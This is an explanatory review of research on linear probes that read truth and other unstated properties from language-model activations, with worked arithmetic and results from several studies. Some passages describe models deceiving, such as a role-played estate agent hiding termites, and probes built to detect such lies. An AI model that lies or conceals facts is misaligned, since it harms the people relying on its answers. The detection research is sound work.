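# Reading truth, evidence strength and other unstated properties from language model activations

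## What it means to read a property from activations

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal states contain. A researcher records the numbers the network computes while processing an input, called activations, and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from them. In language models, the systems behind chatbots, probes can often distinguish true statements from false ones. Other probes predict a user's level of education from a conversation, or how well research supports a medical claim. These results are interesting because the text does not state the property, and because the model sometimes answers incorrectly when asked about it.

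People often sum this up by saying that the model "knows" more than it says. Whether that follows depends on a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

### From a sentence to a vector

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." has about eight tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

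*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two additions to the vector at each position. An attention block adds information gathered from the vectors at the current and earlier positions. A feed-forward block then adds a result computed from the updated vector alone. The running total at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total at the last position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

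Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer for one token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the eight-token sentence about Chicago would produce 256 activations, or about a million numbers. Most probing work on whole statements uses only the activation at the last token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can depend on the entire input.

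Experiments also support reading activations at the end of a statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a model on a sentence placing Toronto in Canada, saved its activations, and pasted them one at a time into a run on the same sentence with Chicago in place of Toronto. Pasting at the city's name moved the model towards answering TRUE, as one would expect, but so did pasting at the last word and the full stop. They chose to read activations at the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, with everything ending in "China" in one cluster.

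### The probe and its direction

Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image networks and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. The comparison fits because the probe has adjustable weights of its own while the network stays frozen: measuring does not change the thing measured. For a yes-or-no property the formula is

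p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds them up, b shifts the total, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies. The usual training method, logistic regression, adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

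A probe is kept simple so that it measures how easily information can be read from a layer. Alain and Bengio point out that, by the data processing inequality, no layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, but later layers can make information easier to get at. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph is useful to someone who must quickly recognize the danger. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error rate of their probes fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 after the last block, even though the layers in between could not have added information about the image.

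A linear probe measures how easily a linear function can extract information from a network's activations. A more powerful probe might first transform the activations into a form that makes the information easy to extract. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a test for this by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who gave each word type a random label that a probe could learn only by memorising it. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, and the gap was smaller for non-linear probes.

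The difference-of-means direction, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean, can be computed without training. It is θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the mean activation of the false ones. It can differ from the direction that logistic regression finds, because logistic regression tilts its boundary to compensate for other features that overlap with the one of interest.

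### A worked example

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two true statements have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones have (1, 3) and (−1, 1).

- The mean of the true statements is (4, 2) and the mean of the false ones is (0, 2).
- The difference-of-means direction is (4, 2) − (0, 2) = (4, 0).
- The true statements score 4×3 + 0×1 = 12 and 4×5 + 0×3 = 20. The false ones score 4 and −4.
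- The point halfway between the means, (2, 2), scores 8, which makes a natural threshold.

The probe labels every statement with a score above 8 as true, and it gets all four right. In the sigmoid formula, w = (4, 0) and b = −8, which gives the statement at (3, 1) a probability of 0.98 and the one at (1, 3) a probability of 0.02. The second number in each activation has no effect on the score because both classes average 2 on it.

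A score of four out of four is weak evidence here, because the same four statements determined the direction. The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate 4,097 training examples perfectly, however they are labelled, even at random. This is why researchers use held-out testing, in which they fit the probe on some examples and score it on others.

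Two new true statements, at (4, 1) and (1.5, 2), score 16 and 6. Two new false ones, at (0, 3) and (1, 0), score 0 and 4. With the threshold at 8, the probe classifies the second true statement as false, so its accuracy is 75%, even though both true statements score higher than both false ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here it is 1.0, and chance would be 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold.

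Accuracy can also mislead when the classes are uneven, because always guessing the most common label can score well. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studies BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, and reports a probe that labels names of people, places and the like with 93.53% accuracy. Always guessing the most common label scores 86.09%. A probe can even score above chance on AUROC but below this kind of baseline on accuracy. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), the median probe reaches an AUROC of 0.718 for evidence strength, but its accuracy is 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for answering "low" every time.

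Transfer is a probe's performance on a topic, dataset or labelling scheme it was not trained on. It is a harder test than held-out examples from the same source. Suppose all true statements on a new topic lie at (2, 5) and all false ones at (2, 1). The old direction, (4, 0), gives every statement a score of 8, so AUROC drops to 0.5. Truth is still decodable on the new topic, but along (0, 4).

The cosine compares two such directions: cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), where |u| is the length of u. It is 1 for identical directions, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for perpendicular ones, such as (4, 0) and (0, 4). In high dimensions, two random directions are usually close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.016 in absolute value, so a value near zero is weak evidence of anything special.

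None of these scores has a fixed meaning. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high or low depends on the model, the probe, the data used for each, and whether the score is compared with always guessing the most common class, a network with random weights, or a classifier trained directly on the text. Belinkov also points out that researchers have to choose the property in advance. A probe for truth tests their guess that the activations encode truth, and the score alone cannot show whether the probe is detecting a closely related property instead.

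### Decodable, represented, used, stated

According to *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), researchers usually conclude that a model represents a variable if the model's hidden states predict it. This inference conflates claims that need different evidence.

- *Decodable*: a probe predicts the property from activations on held-out examples.
- *Represented*: some internal state stands for the property in the model's own processing.
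- *Used*: the information makes a difference to the model's output.
- *Stated*: the model's words convey the property.

Of the four, decodability implies the least about the model. Alain and Bengio trained probes on an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, and its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The digit was decodable, but it would be odd to say that a network with random weights represented it.

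*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it but does not represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a further requirement, that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Under this requirement, if a model takes a false statement to be true, a state that represents truth for the model should read as "true", but scoring the probe against the facts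 will count that reading as an error.

On Yetman's account, a model uses whatever it represents, but use does not imply representation. For example, using a map to soak up spilled milk has nothing to do with the map's content. In many machine-learning papers, "represents" has a much looser meaning, often little more than "decodable", and the word is best avoided where the evidence is a probe score.

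Whether a model uses a property is easier to test, because a researcher can delete the information and see how the model's output changes. Elazar and colleagues trained a probe on BERT's activations, removed the direction it had found, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common class. Before the deletion, a probe predicted with 85.12% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.25% for guessing the most common class. Deleting this property left BERT's accuracy at predicting words almost unchanged, at 94.21% compared with 94.00% before. So the property was decodable, but word prediction did not depend on it at that point in the model. Word prediction did depend on fine-grained parts of speech. Deleting those cut accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56.47%.

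A null result of this kind shows only that the model does not use the property by the route that the experiment cut. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, and when the target word was masked, as in BERT's training, the same deletion lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.71% to 56.89%. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar complication in tiny models trained to close nested brackets. Nesting depth was decodable, with a correlation of about 0.67, and deleting it from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. But further interventions showed that the depth signal helps determine where attention goes, and blocking attention to the matching bracket severely reduced accuracy.

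A model can also use information that probes barely recover, so a failed probe does not show that the model lacks the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in an image model that counts objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changes the model's count, though probes recover little about the count from those activations.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) contains the clearest example of a property that is decodable but not stated. The researchers asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and half did. The model answered YES every time, so its answers carried no information about validity. But a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data. Villuri and colleagues say that the model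 "knows" what the probe can predict and "expresses" what its answer reveals. "Decodable" and "stated" draw the same distinction without suggesting that the model has a mind that withholds information.

### Two senses of "unstated"

A property is unstated when the input text does not spell it out. For example, "The city of Chicago is in Canada" contains no label marking it as true or false. Similarly, Tayebi Arasteh worded claims from US preventive-care recommendations to leave out the official grade.

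A property that the text doesn't state can still be inferred from it. A model computes its activations from the text, so by the data processing inequality they hold no information about the property that the text lacks. The model can still add useful computation by combining the text with what it learned in training. Text baselines are needed to tell how much of that computation a probe detects and how much simple word statistics would reveal anyway.

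A property can also be unstated in the output, either because the model never volunteers it or because the model misreports it when asked. Bajwa and Poesio describe a dashboard, built by other researchers, that uses linear probes to display a chatbot's continually updated estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A chatbot does not normally state these estimates, but it might report them quite well if the user asked, so silence alone is weak evidence of a gap between activations and words. Misreporting is much stronger evidence, and both the YES-only model and the clinical models misreported the property when asked. The clinical models' stated evidence grades were about as accurate as random guessing.

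Arguments about probes use "unstated" in different senses. The case for a linear truth direction depends on truth being unstated in the input, whatever the model outputs. The same is true of claims that evidence strength is decodable or that it is separate from truth. Explanations of how such properties get into activations also assume that the input doesn't state them, since otherwise there would be little to explain. The question of why models fail to state what a probe can predict is about the output, and it applies only when someone has asked the model about the property. Practical uses, such as flagging weakly supported medical claims, require the property to be unstated in both senses, because a probe is unnecessary if the text gives the evidence grade or the model reports it accurately when asked.

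## The finding that truth is linearly readable

Between late 2022 and the middle of 2024, five research groups showed that probes can separate true statements from false ones in language models' activations, and that a linear probe is often enough. The models they used are now old, and the largest had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The groups differed in how they looked for truth and how rigorously they tested their results. A recurring problem was that a probe that did well on plain statements could fail when the word "not" was added.

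### A direction found without labels

An ordinary probe needs training examples labelled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that would work where people cannot supply reliable labels. They searched for truth by using one of its logical properties. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and they expected few other features in a model to behave this way.

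Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-no questions without answers. For "Are cats mammals?" it creates two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the model's activation for each. The two activations differ partly because the texts end in different words. To remove that difference, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each result into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

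L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, measured by how far the two probabilities are from adding up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would make this term zero, so the second term penalizes low confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

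This loss does not use the correct answers, so it cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one, so no score could fall below 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, ranging from common-sense questions to the sentiment of film reviews. The averages here exclude one model that had trained on most of the datasets. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment that made the two possible answers equally frequent. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so contrast-consistent search missed much of what was linearly decodable.

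Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question, to get the model to answer wrongly too. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this one model, the answers got worse while the information in the activations stayed intact.

### Testing on new topics

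In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labeled statements again, but with a harder test. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which countries go with which cities.

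At the best of five layers, average accuracy was 71% for the model OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. Accuracy varied a lot by topic. For LLaMA2-7b, it was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the training data contained more about cities. When they prompted OPT-6.7b with a few labelled statements and had it label the next one, its average accuracy was only 54%.

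The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so these results do not show that truth is *linearly* readable. The researchers supplied almost all the statements, so the model was mostly reading falsehoods, not telling them as the paper's title suggests. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b generated, accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after the researchers used some of the sentences to choose a better threshold.

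The training statements were also nearly all affirmative. As Marks and Tegmark recount, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the classifier failed on statements containing "not". It may have learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the training data.

### Pushing a model towards true answers

A probe's accuracy cannot show whether a model uses what the probe detects. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested for such use by changing a model's activations while it wrote answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions.

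They worked with attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. An attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own vector to the stream. For every head in LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads gave chance accuracy, but the best gave 83.3%. (There are more false answers than true ones in the data, so always guessing "false" would score about 56%.)

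The intervention then has three steps:

1. Rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the best 48.
2. For each of these heads, find a truth direction θ and the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it.
3. Each time the model produces a token, add α·σ·θ to the head's output, where α sets the strength of the push.

TruthfulQA's main score multiplies the rate of true answers by the rate of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always declining to comment. The intervention raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5% for LLaMA-7B and from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. For LLaMA-7B, putting worked examples in the prompt gave a higher score, 49.5%. Making the intervention stronger made the model answer "I have no comment" more often.

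The comparison between directions is more useful as evidence about activations than the headline result. In a separate set of runs on LLaMA-7B, which again started from 30.5%, pushing along random directions gave 31.2%, along the probe's weights 34.8%, and along the difference-of-means direction 42.3%. So the direction of the push matters, and the direction that training picked as best for classifying answers was not the best one for changing them.

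Directions from TruthfulQA also slightly raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 46.6% to 51.3% with no further tuning.

### Simple statements and a visible split

By this point there was evidence that something related to truth could be decoded and that it affected answers, but the datasets were messy and the negation problem was unsolved. Marks and Tegmark responded by writing simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements. Their main datasets cover the locations of cities (1,496 statements), the meanings of Spanish words (354), and comparisons between numbers written as words (1,980 each for "larger than" and "smaller than"). Other datasets insert "not" into the city and Spanish-word statements, or join two city statements with "and" or "or".

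The way the datasets are built rules out some easy shortcuts. Each city appears in one true and one false statement. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so an ending such as "China" does not indicate whether the statement is true. In the "and" dataset, each half is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so the whole statement is true half the time.

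Another dataset, unrelated to facts, contains 10,000 pieces of text whose final token is either the most likely one according to LLaMA-13B or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on this dataset detects probable text. If truth probes only detected how plausible a sentence is, this probe should distinguish true statements from false ones about as well as they do.

Marks and Tegmark analyzed the activations with principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In LLaMA-13B, the true and false statements in each of the simple datasets separated along the top two directions. After they removed the top few directions, almost no linearly readable information about truth remained.

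The split between true and false statements is better evidence than a high probe score. Training a probe means searching thousands of dimensions for any direction that fits the labels, whereas this split was among the largest differences between the activations. It was that large partly because the statements in each of these datasets differed in little except their truth. In the messier datasets that Marks and Tegmark borrowed from other researchers, the directions of greatest variation tended to reflect features such as sentence structure.

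However, true and false statements did not separate along the same direction in every dataset. The truth direction for city statements was roughly perpendicular to the one for negated city statements, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. One explanation is that there is no truth direction, only a separate feature for each kind of statement. Marks and Tegmark favoured the explanation that the activations contain both truth and a second feature whose relation to truth changes between datasets.

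For example, the second feature might be how closely a city and a country are associated. A weak association goes with falsehood in affirmative statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", but with truth in negated ones such as "The city of Chicago is not in Canada". A direction fitted only on affirmative statements would therefore mix association with truth. This account fits the pattern across layers in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned, as if the model computed association first and truth later.

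### Transfer and model size

If the activations contain a general truth direction, a probe trained on one subject should work on another. Marks and Tegmark tested this on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search.

In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, regardless of the probing method. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so the probes are unlikely to have relied on particular words or topics.

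On average, directions found on one subject transferred better to others in larger models. Being better at judging statements would not by itself guarantee this. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models linearly represent more general concepts. The choice of method also mattered less in larger models. Difference of means did worse than the other two methods in the 7B model but about as well in the larger ones. These results cover only three model sizes from a single family, so the trends may not hold more generally.

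Training on statements together with their opposites also helped. For cities, most of the gain came from better results on negated translations, as one would expect when the training examples include "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved transfer to datasets unlike either. This supports the idea that a second feature had been mixed into the direction, since including opposites cancels that feature's correlation with truth.

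The probe for probable text did badly overall. It was accurate on Spanish translations, where the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth is 0.95, but it did worse than chance on other datasets, particularly those where less probable statements tend to be true. So the truth probes were detecting something beyond plausibility, though tests on statements this simple cannot show whether it was truth or something else, such as what people commonly believe.

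### Changing the model's verdict

The patching experiment with Toronto and Chicago had shown that information about a whole statement gathers at its end. The 7B and 13B models showed this pattern for city and translation statements, and the 70B model showed it only for city statements. Marks and Tegmark then asked whether moving the activations at the end of a statement along a truth direction would change whether the model labeled the statement true or false.

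Their prompt gave two Spanish translations, one labelled FALSE and one labelled TRUE, followed by a new translation for the model to label. They measured D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements they added the truth direction to the activations, scaled so that a probe would see the average false statement turn into the average true one. For true statements they subtracted it. The size of the effect on false statements is

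effect = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and steering raises the false average to 0.4, the effect is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. A value of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. The same calculation works in reverse for true statements.

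The results below are all for Spanish translations, so in every row the direction came from a different kind of text.

| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
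| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Changing a model's activations along a direction computed from statements about cities can almost completely reverse its true-or-false judgments about Spanish vocabulary. This is causal evidence that the direction affects the model's output and doesn't just correlate with truth.

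The table also shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to its direction's causal effect. Logistic regression and difference of means classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model, directions trained on the cities data had effects of 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for difference of means. The gap was much smaller in the 70B model. Li and colleagues had also found difference of means more effective in their steering tests.

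The direction for probable text, in the last row, classifies true and false statements poorly, but steering along it still had a substantial effect. Marks and Tegmark point to the 0.95 correlation between probability and truth in the translations, and list the result as a question they could not answer. Because they steered only on translations, the experiment cannot fully separate truth from plausibility. However, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations had a larger effect in all four columns.

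### A second direction for negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of a second feature into an explicit model. Working mainly with LLaMA3-8B, they approximated the activation of each affirmative or negated statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation of the dataset the statement belongs to. The truth label τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but reverses under negation, so that among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

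Suppose activations have two numbers, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). Subtracting μ leaves the following:

- "The city of Chicago is in the United States" is true and affirmative, so τ = 1 and p = 1. The result is (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2).
- "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" is true and negated, so τ = 1 and p = −1. The result is (1, 0) − (0, 2) = (1, −2).

A probe fitted only on affirmative statements finds the direction t_G + t_P, which is (1, 2). It gives the first sentence a score of 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 and the second a score of 1×1 + 2×(−2) = −3. The threshold is 0, so the probe labels the second sentence false even though it is true. Both sentences score 1 along the general direction, (1, 0).

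More generally, this probe gives a true negated statement a score of (t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_P is longer, the score is negative and the probe labels the statement false. If the two vectors have the same length, the score is 0 and the probe performs at chance. If t_G is longer, the probe labels the statement correctly. In LLaMA3-8B, at the layer Bürger and colleagues used, true and false negated statements did not separate along the affirmative direction, so the lengths must be similar there. The formula also reproduces the change that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers. The directions for plain and negated city statements would be nearly opposite where t_P is much longer, perpendicular where the lengths match, and aligned where t_G is much longer.

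Training on both affirmative and negated statements solves this problem. The shift from false to true is proportional to t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and to t_G − t_P for negated ones, so averaging the two shifts cancels t_P. Bürger and colleagues found t_G and t_P by least squares, using equal numbers of statements from each topic.

The researchers then checked whether two directions were enough. After they averaged away variation unrelated to truth, the top two principal components explained more than 60% of the remaining variation, and adding statements with "and" and "or" produced no important third component. The same two-dimensional structure appeared in Gemma-7B-Instruct and LLaMA2-13B-chat. But true and false statements about cities remained separable after the researchers removed both directions, which suggests that some features track truth only within one topic.

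Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that scores statements along t_G and adjusts its threshold for polarity. On new topics it was 93.9% accurate, while ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements was 94.5% accurate. On this test, then, logistic regression needed only the mixed training data to do as well as the new classifier. On statements with "and" and "or", which neither classifier had trained on, the new classifier was 75.1% accurate and logistic regression 70.2%.

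The difference was largest in role-play scenarios where the model had a reason to lie. In one, it played an estate agent who badly needed to sell a house with hidden termites. The new classifier correctly classified 95% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The sample is small and the first author labelled the replies by hand, but the classifier was trained on statements like those about Chicago and could still detect falsehoods that the model had produced itself.

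*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports on probes trained on more than 40 datasets. Adding different kinds of data improved the probes' transfer considerably, while adding more examples mattered less.

### Larger and newer models

Later work extends the finding to text closer to what chatbots normally write. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, had Llama models write long answers, used another model to split them into single claims, and labelled each claim with an automatic fact-checker that searched for sources. They trained probes on claims about a range of topics and tested them on claims from biographies. The probes' AUROC rose from 0.726 for a 3B model to 0.758 for a 405B model.

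That is a small gain for a model 135 times as large, and each probe was tested on claims from its own model, so the test claims differed. A second test avoids this problem by using only text from GPT-4o-mini. AUROC rose from 0.625 with the 3B model's activations to 0.708 with the 405B model's. The benefit of size that Marks and Tegmark saw up to 70B therefore continues at 405B, but these scores are well below the near-perfect results on simple statements.

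A probe can also work on the activations of a model that did not write the text. A probe on the 8B model scored 0.767 on claims written by the 405B model, about the same as the 0.758 from the 405B model's own activations. Much of what these probes detect therefore comes from reading the claim and does not require access to the writer's internal state.

Researchers have also studied how general the truth direction is. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced a linear split between true and false in a one-layer toy model, so the split does not require a large network. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer, so it is risky to judge from a single layer whether a direction is universal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*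 (2026) points out that a probe may fail to transfer because training missed the general direction, and that domain-specific directions may also exist even when a probe transfers. The first problem occurred with negation, where probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones even though a direction that worked for both existed.

Bürger and colleagues' approach also works on a newer model. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used it to fit a truth direction in Qwen3-32B from statements about cities, Spanish translations and their negations. They then trained copies of the model on four sets of invented documents, each giving a different account of why people use AI chatbots, such as to help others or to exploit them. Without refitting the direction, they applied it to claims from all four accounts. In each copy, claims from its own training documents fell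 further towards "true" than the competing claims, and the result held when the researchers negated the claims. The four accounts contradict one another, so the direction tracked what each copy had learned from its documents, whether or not it was true.

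## What a truth probe tracks: truth or something close to it

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. In most truth datasets, the true statements are also more probable as text, more familiar and more widely accepted, so a high score doesn't establish whether the probe detects truth or one of these other properties. In Qwen3-32B, the truth direction moved with the invented documents that each copy had trained on, which suggests that "truth" is not quite the right name for it.

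Five properties go with truth often enough for a probe to pick them up instead. Each differs from truth on some statements:

| Property | A statement where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the text | "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" is true, but people rarely write it. |
| Common opinion | "People use only 10% of their brains" is false, but many people believe it. |
| Recall of a stored association | "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is false, but the name and the city often occur together. |
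| Correctness as an answer | "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs" is true, but it doesn't answer the question of which industry Broadcom operates in. |
| Honest intent | "The company had an account there" was a businessman's true reply to a question about his own Swiss bank accounts. It hid the fact that he had held some. |

Evidence strength is a further candidate, since well-supported claims are more often true.

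### Failure on negated statements

Negation is the simplest way to test whether a probe tracks truth or something that usually accompanies it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and tested it at three layers on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

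| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated, after training on other topics, affirmative only | Negated, after adding this topic's affirmative statements and another topic's negated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe unaffected by the word "not" would get a negated fact wrong whenever it got the affirmative version right, and would score about 18% on negated facts. The probes actually scored between 18% and chance, so negation affected their output, but far too weakly.

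The results in the last column are more damaging, because those probes had trained on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on hundreds of negated statements about another topic, yet still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. They accept that more negated examples would help, but they worry more broadly that supervised training doesn't favor truth over any other property that fits the labels equally well, and it is hard to see how a dataset could rule out all such properties.

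The evidence about negation has not held up well. Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with a second, polarity-sensitive direction while keeping a general truth direction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the models were at fault rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success only meant an AUROC above 0.5, a low bar, but a flaw in the method alone would not explain why the result depends so much on the model.

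Bao and colleagues also trained their probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model on the same statements, so the probes' success on the trained model did not come from fitting arbitrary features.

Correlated features remain a practical concern. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B play honest characters, such as a whistleblower, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. They found the three directions along which the characters' activations differed most, and trained new probes using only the activations' positions along those directions. These probes transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of deception datasets, but sometimes scored lower on the dataset they were trained on. This is what one would expect if ordinary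 probes rely on details specific to their training data.

### Likelihood and common opinion

Likelihood is the easiest alternative to rule out, because Marks and Tegmark compared truth probes with a probe for probable text. Common opinion is harder to rule out, because researchers usually choose facts that nobody disputes. The consistency test of Burns and colleagues doesn't distinguish truth from common opinion either. People who accept a statement generally reject its negation, so a probe for common opinion would pass the test just as well as a probe for truth.

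TruthfulQA is a better test because many of its false answers are popular misconceptions. Li and colleagues' best probe classified its answers well above chance, so truth is decodable to some extent even where it conflicts with popular belief. But they trained that probe on other TruthfulQA answers, so we can't infer from its score whether a probe trained on city locations would label popular misconceptions true or false.

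### Recall of a stored association

A model's correct answers often come from recalling something it learned about the subject. A probe could therefore detect recall and pass for a truth probe. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for errors that also come from recall. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and sorted the wrong answers as follows:

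1. Record the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Run the model again with attention to the subject's name blocked, and record the new probabilities.
3. Measure how far the probabilities moved. (The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions.)
4. If they moved further than the average for correct answers, call the error *associated*. Otherwise call it *unassociated*.

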